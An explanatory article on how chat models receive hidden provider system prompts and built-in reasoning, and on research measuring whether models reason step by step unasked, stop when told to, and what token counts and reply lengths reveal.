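# Hidden system prompts and built-in step-by-step reasoning in chat models: what outsiders can infer from token counts and behaviour

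## What lies between a user's question and a chat model's answer?

A chat model is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a text will continue. The best-known chat models are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. When a problem has several steps, a chat model often writes them out before it states the answer, even if the user did not ask for them.

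The company that runs the model (the provider) may have trained the model to have that habit, or may have placed an instruction ahead of the user's question telling it to respond that way. Either can produce the same words on the screen, and someone outside the company has only the request, the reply, a few usage figures and the time the reply took.

It helps to follow a single question through such a service. Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tried this one in 2022: a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue, so how many blue golf balls are there? (Four.)

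### What joins the question on its way

Suppose a small firm has built a homework helper on OpenAI's models, and a pupil types in the juggler question. The pupil is the user and the firm is the developer. The firm's software reaches the model through an API, an interface that one program uses to send requests to another.

The firm puts a system prompt at the start of the pupil's conversation, with instructions that tell the model how to behave ("explain things to a ten-year-old", say). The provider may add text as well. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, gives every message a role. It reserves the "system" role for OpenAI, while the firm's instructions go in as a "developer" message. It also says that OpenAI may insert system messages, and that developers "may not be aware of the existence or contents" of them. A hidden instruction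 is text that the provider adds and that neither the user nor the developer wrote or can see. Developers reported in 2025 that GPT-5 came with one.

Providers disclose some of what they add. Anthropic publishes a version of the system prompt that starts every conversation in Claude's web and mobile apps. But according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text for current models covers only some chats with web search turned off, and the company does not publish the versions used in other chats. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, so the same model can behave differently in the app and in a developer's program.

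Software then puts all the pieces into a chat template, a fixed format with special markers that show where each message begins and ends and who it is from. OpenAI has published the template for its gpt-oss models. In OpenAI's sample, the system message, which a user would not see, identifies the model as ChatGPT, gives the date, lists the channels in which the model may write, and includes the line "Reasoning: high".

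The model receives the bundle as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also writes its answer in tokens, and providers count and bill by them. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. By that rule, the 28 words of the juggler question come to about 37 tokens. The provider will report a higher count because the template's markers are tokens too. In an example from Anthropic's *Token counting*, the system prompt "You are a scientist" and the message "Hello, Claude" total six words but 14 input tokens. A seven-word question about the weather, sent with the description of one tool (an outside program that the model can call), comes to 403 tokens.

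Some of that overhead can be text written by the provider. In 2024, Anthropic's *Tool use pricing and tokens* stated that the company inserted a special system prompt whenever a developer supplied tools. It listed the prompt's length as 395 tokens for Claude 3 Opus and 159 for the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Why it helps to write out the steps

The model writes its reply one token at a time, working out each token from the text so far, including what it has already written. The earlier parts of a reply can therefore help it with the later parts. In 2022, two research groups showed how much this can matter.

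Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked examples in front of each question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the solution includes the step "5 + 6 = 11" before the answer. Given eight such examples, a large model wrote its own solutions in the same way. The researchers called these intermediate steps a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the method more than doubled the largest models' scores. On problems that needed only one step, the gain was very small or negative.

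Kojima and colleagues then found that the model didn't need the examples if they began its answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems with several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. When the paper illustrates this with the juggler question, the model answers 8 without the added sentence, but with it writes that there are 16 balls, that 8 are golf balls and that 4 of those are blue.

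The 17.7% comes from comparison runs in which the researchers also began the model's answer with the words "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which pushed the model to give a number immediately. The experiment therefore compares answering with steps to answering without them. It does not show how the model would have responded to the question alone, and by 2023 ChatGPT was writing out steps for similar sums without being asked.

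Writing out the steps helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. If the first token of the reply has to be the answer, the model must halve 16 and halve the result within the calculation for that one token. If it writes the steps first, the 8 is already in the text when the model needs to halve it. Wei and colleagues tested whether extra tokens alone would help by having the model write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. Accuracy was about the same as without any steps. It was also about the same when the model gave its reasoning after the answer. At least for the models of that time, the steps had to have content and come before the answer to help.

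### Training and the reasoning mode

Users seldom need to ask for step-by-step reasoning now, because providers build it into their models during post-training, which follows a first, general stage of training. A model fresh from the first stage will continue any text, and might follow a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers in a certain tone and at a certain length, and perhaps shows its working, without needing to be told each time. OpenAI, for example, trains its models on text laid out as conversations, in which the model's turns are always the assistant's.

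Most current models also have a reasoning mode, a built-in setting in which the model writes its reasoning in a separate channel before it replies. (OpenAI uses the term differently, for the choice between its "standard" and "pro" services.) Anthropic's *Thinking* justifies the mode in much the same terms as the 2022 papers: a model that answers in a single pass has no room for scratch work, checking, or a change of approach halfway. In its example, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Claude works through three divisions in the separate channel and gets 21, then begins a visible reply that also sets out to explain the method. The steps in a visible reply may therefore explain work that the model has already finished in the separate channel.

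Users rarely get to read that separate channel in full. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its current models return an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary. Google also offers summaries of Gemini's reasoning. OpenAI says it withholds the original because it may contain material that breaks the company's rules for replies, and because competitors could use it. All three companies charge for all the reasoning tokens, including those they don't show.

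Outsiders also cannot always switch off the reasoning. Anthropic's API rejects any request to disable thinking on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's API rejects a request that sets the reasoning effort of GPT-6.2 Astra to "none". Google offers a "minimal" level on some Gemini models but does not guarantee that it stops the reasoning. Even with reasoning switched on, a model may skip it when a request is simple. An experimenter may therefore be unable to compare replies with and without reasoning.

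### Three places the steps can come from

Suppose the model replies to the pupil, "There are 16 balls, 8 are golf balls and 4 of those are blue, so the answer is 4." The simplest explanation for the steps is that someone asked for them. The pupil may have added "show your working", or the firm may have requested explanations in its system prompt, which it can see but the pupil cannot. A researcher who acts as the developer controls both the system prompt and the user's message, and can remove any such request from them.

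If the model keeps writing out steps after that, a hidden instruction may be the cause, and a sentence or two would be enough. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, guidance in a system prompt shifts Claude's threshold for reasoning on every request in the conversation. The developer writes that guidance, but a provider's text could work the same way.

The remaining possible explanation is training. The model may write out steps because post-training rewarded them or included many examples of them, even when the input contains no instruction to do so.

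These explanations overlap. The line "Reasoning: high" in OpenAI's template is an instruction, but it works only if the model has been trained to understand it. A provider can also use context distillation, which means collecting a model's replies with an instruction present, then training the model to give the same replies without it. If this works well, the model trained this way and the model given the instruction will answer the juggler question alike.

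### Reasoning on the page, withheld, or never written

Some of a model's reasoning appears in the visible reply, where anyone can read and measure it. If it appears there without a visible request, it is called spontaneous reasoning, whether training or a hidden instruction caused it.

Some of the text between the question and the answer is reasoning that the model writes and the provider withholds. These reasoning tokens are still counted in the usage record, which comes back with each reply and gives figures for input, output and reasoning. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, describes a request to say hello world. The reply was "Hello, world!", and the record listed 214 output tokens, 192 of them reasoning.

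That leaves 22 tokens for two words and their punctuation. OpenAI explains that some models also generate formatting tokens, which mark off channels and other parts of a message, never appear in the text, and may not be listed separately in the record. The total can therefore exceed the number of tokens in the visible reply even when the reasoning figure is zero, so anyone who subtracts one from the other to estimate hidden reasoning will count formatting tokens as reasoning.

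Models also do some computation that produces no text. On SingleEq, a set of easier arithmetic problems, Kojima and colleagues' model got 74.6% right when it had to answer immediately and 78.0% when it wrote out steps. It could solve most of the problems inside the network while producing the answer. This work doesn't appear in usage records and leaves no transcript for a provider to withhold. A short, correct reply to the juggler question is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a hidden chain of thought.

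### What each side can see

How much an outsider can observe depends on how they use the model. The pupil sees the text of the reply and how long it took. The firm, which uses the API, also gets a usage record with a separate count of reasoning tokens. Google reports this count for Gemini, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes one for Claude. The input token count is less reliable for inferring what the provider has added. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Token counting* warned that its counts might include tokens that the company had added automatically and did not charge for, so the count could differ from the number billed.

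The delay before a reply appears is a rougher clue to how much the model has reasoned. Google says that a model at its highest reasoning level may take much longer to produce the first visible token. But the delay also depends on how the provider sends the reply. Anthropic says that visible text starts sooner when the server does not transmit the reasoning, even though the model writes just as much of it.

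Outsiders can also repeat a question over months and watch for changes in the answers. If the provider publishes dated system prompts, they can compare those changes with changes in the prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points to two such prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025 and January 2026. He adds that Anthropic does not publish dated prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

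Only the provider has the complete input, the complete output, including the unedited reasoning, and the training data. Open-weight models reduce this advantage. Their makers publish the parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone can run the model on their own machine and control every token that goes in. The chat template is also public. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's report on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, lists places where the template published with the model departs from OpenAI's own description of the format. A researcher can give such a model the juggler question with no instructions around it. If the steps still appear, no hidden instruction can be the cause, but the published parameters do not show which training examples produced the behaviour.

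## Do chat models reason step by step unasked, and do they stop when told to?

Kojima and colleagues did not test questions with nothing added. Chen, Chen and colleagues did so in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* (April 2023), a few months after ChatGPT's release. They gave ChatGPT test questions in three ways: alone, with an answer cue at the end ("Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is"), and with "Let's think step by step".

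One question describes a tower of 32 blocks, of which 4 are blue, twice as many are yellow and the rest are red. Given only the question, ChatGPT set up an equation, worked out that there were 8 yellow blocks and got the answer of 20 red ones. GPT-3 and Codex, two older OpenAI models, showed no working and got it wrong or gave up.

ChatGPT's scores, as percentages of correct answers, show where the habit held:

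| Test | Question alone | With answer cue | With step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 75.8 | 44.0 | 74.4 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 53.5 | 31.1 | 53.9 |
| MultiArith (sums with several steps) | 91.8 | 79.0 | 96.0 |
| SingleEq (easier sums) | 90.7 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 87.3 | 86.3 | 81.8 |
| Joining last letters | about 3 | 1.0 | 70.4 |
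| Tracking swapped objects | 27.7 | 30.7 | 58.9 |

Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step did not help it on GSM8K, presumably because it was already writing out the steps. But when asked to join the last letters of the words in a name (so that "Ada Lovelace" gives "ae"), it almost always failed unless the researchers asked for steps. In a puzzle about three players who swap coloured balls, ChatGPT named the wrong ball when it answered straight away and the right one when it had to follow the swaps in writing. So in 2023 it wrote out steps unasked for arithmetic, but not for every problem that needed them. Chen and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had memorised the step-by-step instruction during training on arithmetic.

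They did not explain why the answer cue lowered scores so much. Most likely, ChatGPT completed the unfinished sentence with a number before writing any steps, as Kojima and colleagues' model had. The losses fit this explanation. Scores fell by 32 points on GSM8K, 22 on AQuA and 13 on MultiArith, but by only 1 to 3 points on the two easier sets, where a model can often answer correctly without writing out steps.

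### When ChatGPT showed its working, and when it stopped

Even within arithmetic, ChatGPT did not always show its working. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, gave it 401 expressions with little more than the word "Calculate:" in front. For (88 − 42) × (33 × 41) − (13 − 27), it worked out the brackets, multiplied, and reached the correct answer, 62,252. For easy expressions, it wrote only the answer. When the researchers asked it to solve the long expression step by step, it wrote much the same working but made a multiplication error, and its answer was 100 too high. Across the set, asking for steps lowered accuracy from 74% to 66%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring program, which took the last number in a reply as the answer, because a long explanation can end on a different number.

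With the one-line system prompt "You are an accurate calculator.", ChatGPT stopped explaining and gave only answers, even though the prompt doesn't mention explanations. Its overall accuracy was 75%. On the long expressions, accuracy dropped from 68% to 64%, a difference of one question out of 25. Outsiders can't assume that a model's terse answers come from its training, since a hidden system prompt about something else could have caused them.

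Chen and colleagues inferred from scores and sample replies that ChatGPT tends to reason step by step unasked, while Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski counted the replies that contained reasoning in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022; a later version covers GPT-4). They used cognitive reflection tests, which are puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if bats in a cave double in number every day and fill the cave in 60 days, when was it half full? The answer is day 59, though many people say day 30. The researchers prepared 150 new puzzles and scored the replies by hand. Most of OpenAI's earlier models had answered with a phrase or a sentence, but ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out reasoning in 97% of its replies and ChatGPT-4 in about 85%.

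When the prompt also asked for the shortest possible answer, with no explanation, the share of replies with reasoning fell to 0% for both models. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed, and ChatGPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%.

In these results, the models appear to reason unasked, stop when told to, and lose little by stopping. However, the puzzles are easy to answer without step-by-step reasoning because each type has a shortcut. For the bats, it is to subtract one from the total. When the researchers showed an older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, seven solved puzzles of the doubling kind, its accuracy on that kind rose from 12% to 92%. A problem with no such shortcut would be a harder test of whether a model can stop.

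### How to tell whether a model has stopped

In October 2026, Lei, Lin and colleagues ran that test on a much larger scale in *Thinking Inertia*. They used three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 (4, 32 and 235 billion parameters), along with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini-3-Flash. Developers can turn off the reasoning mode in all of these except Gemini, whose lowest setting is "minimal".

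The researchers set up six conditions:

| Condition | Reasoning mode | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | on | nothing |
| Thinking off | off | nothing |
| Step by step | off | "Think step by step." |
| Soft | off | a request not to explain, beyond a very short lead-in |
| Strict | off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Prefix | off | the start of the reply itself: "The answer is", then an open box |

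In the first five, they also asked for the final answer in a box, mathematical formatting that a program can find. The strict condition asks for the final answer alone, so it produces requested answers.

The questions came from six datasets in three formats: yes-or-no (BoolQ and StrategyQA), multiple-choice (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and free-response (GSM8K and MATH). The first five conditions produced 477,240 replies.

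Lei and colleagues looked at the text of each reply, whereas earlier studies had often taken a short reply, or the lack of a separate reasoning block, as a sign that a model was not reasoning. Lei's team split each reply into the final answer and any visible text before it, and computed two percentages.

The Empty-Thinking Rate is the share of replies in which the program can read the answer and finds no substantive text before or after it.

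The Explicit Inference Rate is the share of all replies in which the text before the answer contains a step of reasoning about the question. GPT-5.5 read the question and that text, but had no information about which model wrote it, under which condition, or whether the answer was right. It gave the text one of five labels: generic or off-topic text, a restatement of the question, a relevant statement with no inference, explicit reasoning, or unclear. Only "explicit reasoning" counts towards the rate, and a reply with no text before the answer counts as having no reasoning.

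Take the juggler with 16 balls. A bare "4" in its box counts towards the Empty-Thinking Rate. "The answer is 4" counts towards neither rate. "Half of 16 is 8, and half of 8 is 4" counts as explicit inference, short as it is. (The long-answer share, by contrast, looks only at whether a requested answer runs past 16 tokens.)

The labels appear reliable. Five people labelled a sample of 600 replies from the thinking-off and strict conditions, and on average agreed with GPT-5.5 about explicit reasoning in 98.8% of cases. The sample includes 198 replies with no text to judge, so agreement on those was automatic. Without them, the figure is about 98%. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave similar rates.

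### Switching reasoning off, then asking for the answer alone

These are the Explicit Inference Rates for all six models together:

| Answer format | Thinking off | Strict request |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

With the reasoning mode off, the models still reasoned in nearly every reply to an open-ended question, even though the researchers had asked only for a boxed answer. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did so in more than 99% of their open-ended replies. The researchers ran these two models on their own machines, so no provider could have added an instruction to reason.

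Switching reasoning off mostly stopped the models from writing out their working on yes-or-no questions, but adding "Think step by step" could bring it back. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer every time on BoolQ, but only 38.3% of the time once the researchers added that sentence. GPT-5.4 was the main exception and still gave mostly bare answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions when told to think step by step.

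Lei and colleagues call the persistence of visible reasoning "thinking inertia", and they found it mostly in Qwen3 models. The 62% in the table makes it look more general because the models were sampled unevenly. They tested the two smaller Qwen models on every question and the other four models on samples, so the smaller two supply about three-fifths of the open-ended replies. Under the strict request, Qwen3-4B still reasoned in 97.8% of its open-ended replies, Qwen3-32B in 56.7% and Qwen3-235B in 98.9%. The published rates and sample sizes imply a combined rate of about 18% for DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

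### What it costs to stop

On open-ended questions, the move from thinking off to the strict request lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average. That average leaves out Gemini, whose reasoning the researchers could not fully switch off. The separate figures are more informative:

| Model | GSM8K: bare answers under strict request | GSM8K: change in accuracy | MATH: bare answers under strict request | MATH: change in accuracy |
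|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

Two of the models kept reasoning and lost almost no accuracy. The other three often or always gave answers without steps, and their accuracy fell by 21 to 28 points, averaged across the two tests. The same pattern appears within one model, Qwen3-32B. On GSM8K it usually gave only an answer, and its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 44.4%. On MATH, which is generally harder, it still wrote out steps for most questions and lost only 6 points.

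This also helps to reconcile the study with the cognitive reflection tests. In both, OpenAI's models stopped reasoning step by step when told to. ChatGPT-4 lost 7 points on puzzles with a shortcut, while GPT-5.4, a much later model, lost more than 20 on word problems that need several steps. In *Thinking Inertia*, the models' average accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed at around 85% under the strict request.

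The prefix condition goes further, because the researchers write the beginning of the reply and leave the model to fill in the box. Unlike a forced answer, which also cuts the reply off after a few tokens, this condition let the model continue. They tried it on the Qwen models and DeepSeek and scored the first boxed answer. Average accuracy fell from 83.9% with thinking off to 74.7% with the prefix on yes-or-no questions, from 77.7% to 59.9% on multiple choice, and from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended questions.

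Some of the reasoning moved into the answer itself or the text after it. Qwen3-4B's first answers to open-ended questions were right only 18.6% of the time, and it reasoned in the text that followed 98.9% of the time. Qwen3-235B once wrote the whole calculation in the answer box: 170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160. When asked whether a certain crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress, it answered yes, compared the sizes, and corrected its answer to no.

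When the researchers put the prefix at the end of the user's message instead, it had little effect on accuracy. Qwen3-32B scored 93.6% on GSM8K that way, against 93.4% with no prefix. In 2023, an answer cue at the end of the question had lowered ChatGPT's score on the same test by about 32 points. The newer models evidently treated the cue as part of the question and began their replies as usual. An experimenter may have to write the start of a current model's reply to find out what it can do without step-by-step reasoning, and not every provider allows that.

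### The same question in three formats

The tests with open-ended answers are both mathematical, so the comparison above mixes format with subject. To separate them, Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and rewrote them in the other two formats. They gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B with reasoning off:

| Version of the question | Accuracy | Bare answers | Explicit inference |
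|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this proposed answer correct?" | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.90% |
| Multiple choice | 77.8% | 10.5% | 86.95% |
| Open-ended | 52.6% | 0% | 90.14% |

One question asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. Under the strict request, Qwen3-32B replied "yes" to the version that proposed 50 and chose option C in the multiple-choice version. For the open-ended version, it worked through Pythagoras' theorem before giving 50, despite the instruction not to reason.

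The question format matters even when the mathematics stays the same. The accuracy column is a poor guide to how much the format matters, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on an open-ended one. Switching from multiple choice to open-ended questions changed the amount of visible reasoning much less than switching from multiple choice to yes-or-no questions.

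Whether a model writes out steps also depends on the subject. On ordinary MMLU questions, which are all multiple choice, Qwen3-32B with reasoning off gave a bare answer to every sociology question and to no abstract algebra question. Lei and colleagues suggest that models keep writing steps where the answer takes more computation, which would explain both patterns. Their suggestion doesn't explain why, with the same setting, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to all 895 of MMLU's "moral scenarios" questions while Qwen3-4B, from the same family, gave a bare answer to none.

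### Why reasoning leaks into the reply

A model with a reasoning switch uses the same parameters whether the switch is on or off, so turning it off doesn't remove what the model learned about reasoning. In Qwen3, when a developer turns reasoning off, the chat template inserts an empty reasoning block, and the model writes its reply after it.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size that has no reasoning mode. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,384 tokens with reasoning on and 958 with it off, while the older model averaged 703. On the harder competition problems of AIME24, Qwen3-8B with reasoning off wrote 4,062 tokens and the older model 1,729. In its MATH500 replies with reasoning off, Qwen3-8B used words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" 646 times, while the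 older model never used them.

The researchers then had another model judge the replies of three Qwen3 models with reasoning off. It found reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of the replies. However, the sample question in the paper opens with a request to "reason step by step". If the other questions did too, the visible steps were what the user had asked for. The older model's average of 703 tokens suggests that it was writing steps as well. The extra length and the self-corrections are better evidence of a leak. In one reply, Qwen3-8B stopped partway to write that its result was not correct, which is typical of text in the separate channel.

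To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained several versions of one base model. The version trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens on MATH500 and got 53.1% right. Another was trained on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it averaged 2,971 tokens, used words that signal reasoning more than 64,000 times and got 77.4% right. Training on reasoning had therefore made its answers longer and more accurate even with reasoning switched off. The effect varied between benchmarks. On AIME24, the same version averaged only 854 tokens and used such a word once.

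A different training recipe reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. The new recipe used more examples and trained the model on reasoning first and the mixture second. With reasoning off, replies on MATH500 shrank from 1,085 tokens to 585 at about the same accuracy. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), by some of the same researchers, describes the off setting in released models as "a softened form of thinking".

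Further training can also make the leak larger. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning with reasoning turned off. In this method, the model tries each problem several times, and the training makes the successful kinds of reply more likely. The reward depended on the final answer, not on style. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, its average reply grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and its use of words like "wait" rose from 1.3 per reply to 13. Among replies to the same question, those the training favoured read more like the model's own reasoning-mode text, so each round pushed the model further towards that style.

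Zhu and colleagues then exaggerated the effect by multiplying the change that training had made to the parameters. When they tripled the change, 51% of replies contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, although the template had already closed the block. The original model never wrote that marker in 1,260 replies with reasoning off. Across the exaggerated versions, the marker typically appeared about nine-tenths of the way through the reply, as it does in reasoning mode. This is hard to explain if the model had simply learned a new way of solving problems.

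Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, estimated how much of the improvement from such training depends on the leak. They recorded a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) with reasoning on and off, and used the average difference as a direction between the two settings. They measured how far training had moved the model in that direction, then subtracted that movement while the model was answering and checked how much of the accuracy gain disappeared.

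The researchers estimated that 42% to 79% of the gain depended on the leak in nine trained versions of three small open-weight models. Subtracting a random direction made almost no difference. The procedure also made the replies more repetitive, so some of the lost accuracy could come from damage to the models. But damage alone would not explain why accuracy rose in two other versions, which training had moved away from reasoning and made less accurate, when the researchers reversed that movement.

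Rewarding correct answers while the reasoning mode is off could therefore be enough to produce a model that shows its working unasked, even if the provider never intended it. These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the companies behind the largest commercial models do not publish enough about their training to show whether the same happened with those models.

### Which current models still have a switch

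Lei and colleagues' comparison requires turning reasoning off, which was possible with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's current documentation lists seven levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", but the available levels depend on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra, like Anthropic's current flagships, has no off setting.

Some open-weight models also offer no way to turn reasoning off. Tinfoil, which hosts open-weight models, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as always reasoning on its service, but other hosts may offer different settings. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the restriction comes from the message format, which defines only low, medium and high reasoning effort.

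A researcher can still ask a model that reasons in a separate channel to give the answer alone. But if the problem requires halving 16 twice, a reply of just "4" would show only that the model left its working out of the reply. It might have done both steps in the separate channel first.

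## What does the length of an answer reveal?

Lei and colleagues used another model to check whether the replies contained reasoning. A simpler method is to give a model the same questions under several instructions and compare how many tokens it writes each time.

For the juggler question, a bare "4" takes a token or two, and a sentence that halves 16 and then halves 8 takes a few dozen. Suppose a model writes 120 tokens when asked to reason step by step, 110 when given only the question, and 3 when asked for the answer alone. The model probably reasoned in the 110-token reply, because that reply is nearly as long as the step-by-step one and far longer than the answer needs to be.

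That last judgement requires some idea of how long an answer needs to be. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) defines a "minimal sufficient answer" as the shortest reply that raters still find correct, clear and sufficient. The juggler question needs only one number, but explaining how a refrigerator works takes a paragraph, so a long reply to that question would tell an outsider very little. The method suits questions with short answers, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from school mathematics.

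*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small comparison of two versions of Qwen3-4B on 500 GSM8K questions. The "Instruct" version averaged 24 tokens per reply when told not to reason. Under a neutral prompt, its replies were closer in length to those it gave when asked for steps than to these short ones, so it was probably reasoning without being asked but could stop when told to. The "Thinking" version still averaged 575 tokens when told not to reason.

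The position of the answer in a reply is also informative, since a model that reasons first will put its answer late. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared step-by-step with direct answers for 14 models on 20 datasets in *To CoT or not to CoT?* To check that the direct replies were direct, they counted the characters before the answer in each one. The average was under 60 for every model and dataset. An average that low rules out a model that usually reasons first, though a minority of replies could still have started with reasoning.

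### Three ways to put the same question

Researchers measure a model's gain from step-by-step reasoning by subtracting its accuracy when it answers directly (the baseline) from its accuracy when it writes out the steps. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons of this kind. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer as well, which could raise the baseline and make the gain look smaller than it is.

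Their own study compares two baselines. For the requested baseline, they asked for the final answer alone. For the forced baseline, they also wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and let it add at most 16 tokens. This is how one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, dealt with a question about what to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3:

| Condition | What the researchers added | Reply |
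|---|---|---|
| Step by step | "Let's think step by step." | 218 tokens, ending in 3/2 (correct) |
| Requested answer | "Give only the final answer, without any working." | 84 tokens, with an explanation of reciprocals, ending in 3/2 (correct) |
| Forced answer | the same request, and the opening of the box | 12 tokens: 10 × 3/2 (wrong) |

In the second case, the model explained its answer although it was told not to. In the third, it had no room to explain, and it wrote out the whole multiplication when only the multiplier was requested.

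The 16-token limit matters because a model whose reasoning is cut short may otherwise continue it in the answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that several models did this. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a stricter method for multiple-choice questions, which closes DeepSeek-R1's reasoning block, opens an answer field and allows a single token.

Ariel and colleagues ran all three conditions on 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. They repeated the experiment on six larger models, the biggest with 675 billion parameters, and on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship. They turned off the reasoning mode in every model that had one.

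The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (only the 398 problems with numerical answers) and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. A fourth test, HotpotQA, was held back until the analysis of the others was finished. Its questions require the model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages.

Small changes in phrasing can change a model's accuracy, so every condition used 24 prompt templates that varied the wording and layout of the request. Each model kept its chat template, which is separate from these. Another 24 prompt templates were used to check the conclusions.

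### How often models answer at length

The long-answer share, w, is the proportion of a model's requested answers that are longer than 16 tokens, the limit for a forced answer. An outsider can calculate it without knowing the correct answers.

On average, the open-weight models answered at length 43% of the time on each of the two mathematics tests and 32% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard. The average hides a great deal, since individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. Neither size nor maker is much of a guide, as a few of the models show:

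| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 27% | 11% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 41% | 8% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3, 675 billion | 0.3% | 11% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 10% | 39% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5, 125 billion | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen4-Max (size not published) | 76% | 76% | 39% |

The Qwen rows show that a result for one release may not hold for the next. Lei and colleagues found that some Qwen3 models were very hard to stop. The large Qwen3.5 model almost always stopped when told to, but Qwen4-Max usually did not.

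Models were more likely to give long answers to hard questions. Ariel's team rated a question's difficulty for each model by how often the other models got it wrong when forced. On both mathematics tests, each 10-point increase in difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11. The effect is modest but fairly consistent, appearing in 23 of 28 models on GSM8K and 22 of 29 on MATH-500.

The wording of the request made a much larger difference. With no instruction about working, practically every reply on GSM8K ran past 16 tokens (w = 1.00). When the researchers wrote "Do not show any working under any circumstances", w was still 0.33. Across all six requests they tried, accuracy on forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%.

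These counts show that a model writes at length, but not why. The researchers ran the 29 open-weight models themselves, so no provider could have added a hidden instruction, although the Mistral models' chat templates include a default system message. They sent Qwen4-Max their request as the only message and could not see what Alibaba might have added before it. Alibaba billed them for no reasoning tokens, which is consistent with the model reasoning in the visible reply.

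### How much of the gain the baseline already contains

If long requested answers contain reasoning, they should be right about as often as step-by-step answers. On MATH-500 they came close, at 38.0% correct against 46.9% when the same models answered the same questions step by step. Forced answers from those models to those questions were right 17.7% of the time. Short requested answers did about as well as forced ones, at 24.3% correct against 27.9% for forced answers to the questions that got short answers.

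This makes it possible to estimate how far a requested baseline understates the gain. Let C be a model's accuracy step by step, F its accuracy when forced, and R its accuracy when asked for the answer alone. Assume that long requested answers are right as often as step-by-step ones, and short requested answers as often as forced ones. Then

R = wC + (1 − w)F

The gain over requested answers is C − R. Substituting for R gives

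C − R = C − wC − (1 − w)F = (1 − w)(C − F)

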